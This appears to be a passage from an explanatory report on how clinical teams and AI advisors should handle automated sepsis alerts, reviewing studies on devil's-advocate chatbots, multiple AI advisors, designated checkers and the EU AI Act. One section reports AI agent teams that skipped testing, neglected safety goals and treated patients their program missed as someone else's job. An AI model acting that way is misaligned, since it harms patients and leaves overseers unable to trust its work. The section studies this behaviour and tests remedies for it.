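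All these experiments tested individuals. With an alert, it is also hard to have people write down their own estimates first, because the alert is the reason for the meeting and everyone has already seen it. A hospital could page staff to "assess bed 12" and hold back the score until they have written down an estimate. They would know that something had triggered the page, but not how high the score was.

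### A devil's advocate

A *devil's advocate* argues against whatever a group is inclined to believe. People who play the part often argue weakly because they don't mean it. They may also worry about annoying their colleagues, a problem software doesn't have because it has no standing in the group to lose.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) again had groups predict who would reoffend. The 350 participants, in 120 groups, wrote private predictions, saw a recommendation from a program called RiskComp and then discussed the case. In some groups, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 challenged either RiskComp's recommendation or the majority's view. It either asked questions only at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

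Of the four versions of the devil's advocate tested, only the one that kept challenging RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate, by roughly 6 percentage points. The evidence for that gain is weak, because a difference this large would arise by chance almost 5% of the time, and testing four versions made a chance result more likely. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong.

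Groups with the successful version of the devil's advocate chatbot wrote about 200 more words and rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 without a devil's advocate). The chatbot repeated itself and asked about facts that nobody had.

Córdova and colleagues built software that had a stronger effect. They gave 138 three-person groups a hidden-profile task about three candidates for a faculty job. The software had no information about the candidates' qualities.

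| Group | Chose the best candidate unanimously |
|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| AI that wrote to each member privately | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| AI that wrote to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) |

A group's answer counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for someone, so part of the gain may have come from persuading a hesitant third member to agree with the other two. The AI that wrote to everyone also helped groups share more information. They mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that were each known to only one member, compared with 1.7 without AI. The software combined summaries, prompts and counterarguments, so the effect of playing devil's advocate can't be separated from the rest.

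*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups in which three people played senior staff and one played a junior who disagreed with them. When an AI raised counterarguments of its own, juniors were more satisfied with the discussion. In another version, juniors could also send the AI their objections privately, and it presented them as its own. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one senior. Juniors felt less safe in this version because they watched the seniors brush their ideas aside, and their average safety rating fell from 4.25 to 3.17.

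In this experiment, an AI presented a junior's objection as its own, as it might for a hospital nurse who is afraid to contradict a consultant. This protected the junior's identity but made the objection easier to ignore. The final decisions mostly stayed with the seniors' view in either version. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors should have listened.

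### Several AI advisors

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people, working alone, predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on speed dates wanted to meet again. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again.

On two of the three tasks, people gave better answers with advice from three AIs than from one. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74%. Using five AIs didn't improve answers further, and when the five split three to two, people did no better than before they saw the advice.

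Agreement among the AIs strongly influenced people's answers. The table shows how often people advised by three AIs kept a right answer when most of the AIs were wrong.

| Task | All three AIs disagreed with the person | Two disagreed and one agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Giving in to a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are right in 93% of the cases where they all agree. Participants were right 64% of the time on average before seeing advice. If a person with that accuracy disagreed with the unanimous panel, the panel would still be right about 88% of the time.

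But these AIs were simple models trained on the same data, so they often made the same mistakes. For the income task, the published switching rates imply that when a unanimous panel contradicted the participant, it was right only about half the time. A team that consults three chatbots should therefore check whether the chatbots had different information before treating their agreement as confirmation. The results also suggest showing any dissent among the advisors, not just the majority answer.

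### Replacing the red banner with a number

The hospital's red banner doesn't show how far a score is above the threshold. Suppose the 585 alerts in the example of 10,000 cases fall into two bands. The stronger band has 45 true and 45 false alerts, and the weaker one has 45 true and 450 false. If a miss is five times as harmful as a needless response, responding is worthwhile when the probability that an alert is true is above about 17%.

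| What the team sees | Best policy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert, 15% true | Ignore every alert | 500 |
| Two kinds, 50% and 9% true | Respond only to the stronger kind | 320 |

The split is invented, but a graded alert can improve decisions in this way without any improvement in the model behind it. The benefit depends on people using the grades properly. According to *First Impressions* (2026), an earlier experiment on estimating house prices found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust it to the right degree. But the quiz players who relied on confidence scores to choose between their AI partners did little better than chance.

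The "15%" also needs a label. It should mean the share of similar alerts at that hospital that turned out to be true, not the estimated likelihood that the sensors are working, which is roughly what NORAD's "high confidence" meant. None of the experiments above tested graded alerts in groups.

### One person who must check

When an alert goes to several people, each may assume that another will check it. The most detailed recent test of a remedy for this used AI agents instead of people. It built on *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned Than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams of AI agents pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but gave less attention to ethics and safety.

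In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of one manager and eight programmers.

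With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it had missed patients, they often treated the problem as someone else's job.

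Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped with most models. Only combining a safety lead with a written statement of the safety goals worked reliably with all five models.

This evidence is about AIs and may not apply to people. Developers train AIs to stay within an assigned task, which may explain much of the failure, while people in a meeting have other reasons to stay silent. Still, Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

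The person's title also matters. In this task, "safety" meant catching more patients at greater expense, and a doctor named safety lead might feel obliged to act on every alert. When alerts are usually false, that person's job should instead be to find out whether each one is true and tell the others what they checked.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, interpret their output, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since training about the bias only partly helped Skitka's students.

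The rule that two people must check is narrower, applying to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate checks are important because two people who look at the same screen together may make the same mistake.

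If two independent checkers each wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and wrongly reject 10% of true ones, requiring both to confirm a match lets through only 1% of false matches but rejects 19% of true ones.

The European Commission notes exceptions for law enforcement and border control in its summary. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for these uses, and for migration and asylum, if they consider the requirement disproportionate. In some of these uses, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

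None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, including remote biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

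### The 15% alert, step by step

The three clinicians who receive a sepsis alert at two in the morning could combine these measures in one procedure. The table lists the strongest evidence for each step, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before any alert, agree how harmful a miss is compared with a needless response, and name a checker for each shift | Untested | Planning time |
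| 2. Show the share of similar alerts that were true | Tested in individuals | Keeping the figure up to date |
| 3. Start harmless steps at once, such as taking blood for a test | Untested | Many unneeded tests |
| 4. Have the checker examine the patient and the sensors | Tested in individuals, and in teams of AIs | About 5 minutes, and some real cases dismissed |
| 5. Have everyone write an estimate and what they know apart from the alert | Tested in individuals | A minute or two, and some good advice rejected later |
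| 6. Share observations before opinions | Tested in groups | A longer call |
| 7. Ask the AI advisor for missing facts and for objections | Tested in groups, with mixed results | More talk and some irritation |
| 8. Write a second estimate, then compare it with the agreed threshold | Untested | A minute or two |

Suppose the hospital considers a missed infection five times as harmful as needless treatment, so it treats when the chance of infection exceeds about 17%. Based on the alert alone, the chance is 15%, just below that threshold.

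The checker confirms that the sensor is attached and that the patient looks unwell. If this check is as reliable as the one made by the nurse who had time to examine each alert, the chance rises to 42%. The nurse then reports that the patient has just come back from physiotherapy. If that divides the odds by three, the chance falls to 20%, which still favors treatment.

The AI advisor now argues that the fast pulse and the blood results point to infection. The score already included both, so the estimate should stay at 20%. The team would multiply the odds by 18 again and reach 81% if it mistook this argument for a second, independent alert.

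The advisor would be more useful if it found something the score had left out. For example, it might find an old clinic note saying that the patient takes steroids, which can raise the white blood cell count. If this halves the odds, the chance falls to 11%, and the team should wait for the blood test.

The checker can save a lot of time. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and a 10-minute call takes 30 minutes of total staff time. Calls about all 585 alerts would take about 290 hours. Checking every alert first and holding calls only about the 171 that pass would take about 134.

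The checker also dismisses 18 real cases. If the team treated every patient whose alert passed the check, it would avoid 396 needless treatments compared with treating after every alert. The check is therefore worthwhile if a miss is less than 22 times as harmful as a needless treatment (396 divided by 18). At the hospital's ratio of five, the total loss would be 239 units, compared with 500 for ignoring every alert and 545 for treating after every alert.

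These figures assume that a 15-minute delay does no harm. If waiting would be dangerous, the team should treat first and then discuss whether to continue.

### What to record

A hospital can later work out whether its teams overreact only if it keeps more than the final decision. For each alert, it should record:

- what each person saw, and when, including any score or AI recommendation
- each person's private estimate and confidence, before the advisor's recommendation and after the discussion
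- what each person knew apart from the alert
- which data the advisor used, and whether the score had already included them
- the threshold, the decision, the reason for it and the time it took
- whether the patient turned out to be infected, even if the checker or the team dismissed the alert

The first private estimate is needed to tell whether the advisor changed anyone's mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when a person and the AI initially disagree: the person keeps a right answer, switches from a right answer to a wrong one, switches from a wrong answer to a right one, or keeps a wrong answer. Comparing members' second estimates with the final decision shows whether someone went along with a plan they privately doubted.

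The estimates can show that a team trusts alerts too much, even when every decision it made was defensible. If a team's estimates average 40% over 20 alerts, about eight of those alerts should prove true. If only three do, as an accuracy of 15% would predict, the team is very probably overestimating, because a result that low would occur less than 2% of the time if 40% were right. A committee that sees four alerts a year would need five years to collect 20, so several hospitals might have to pool their records.

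The hospital needs to measure outcomes carefully, because treatment can cure an infection before anyone confirms it, making a correct alert look false. Taking blood before the first dose, as in step 3, reduces this problem. The hospital should also follow up a sample of patients who had no alert, because otherwise nobody will count the cases the machine missed.

A hospital could discourage overly cautious estimates by keeping all estimates out of personnel files and using them only to study the procedure, but it might not be able to promise that a court would never see them.
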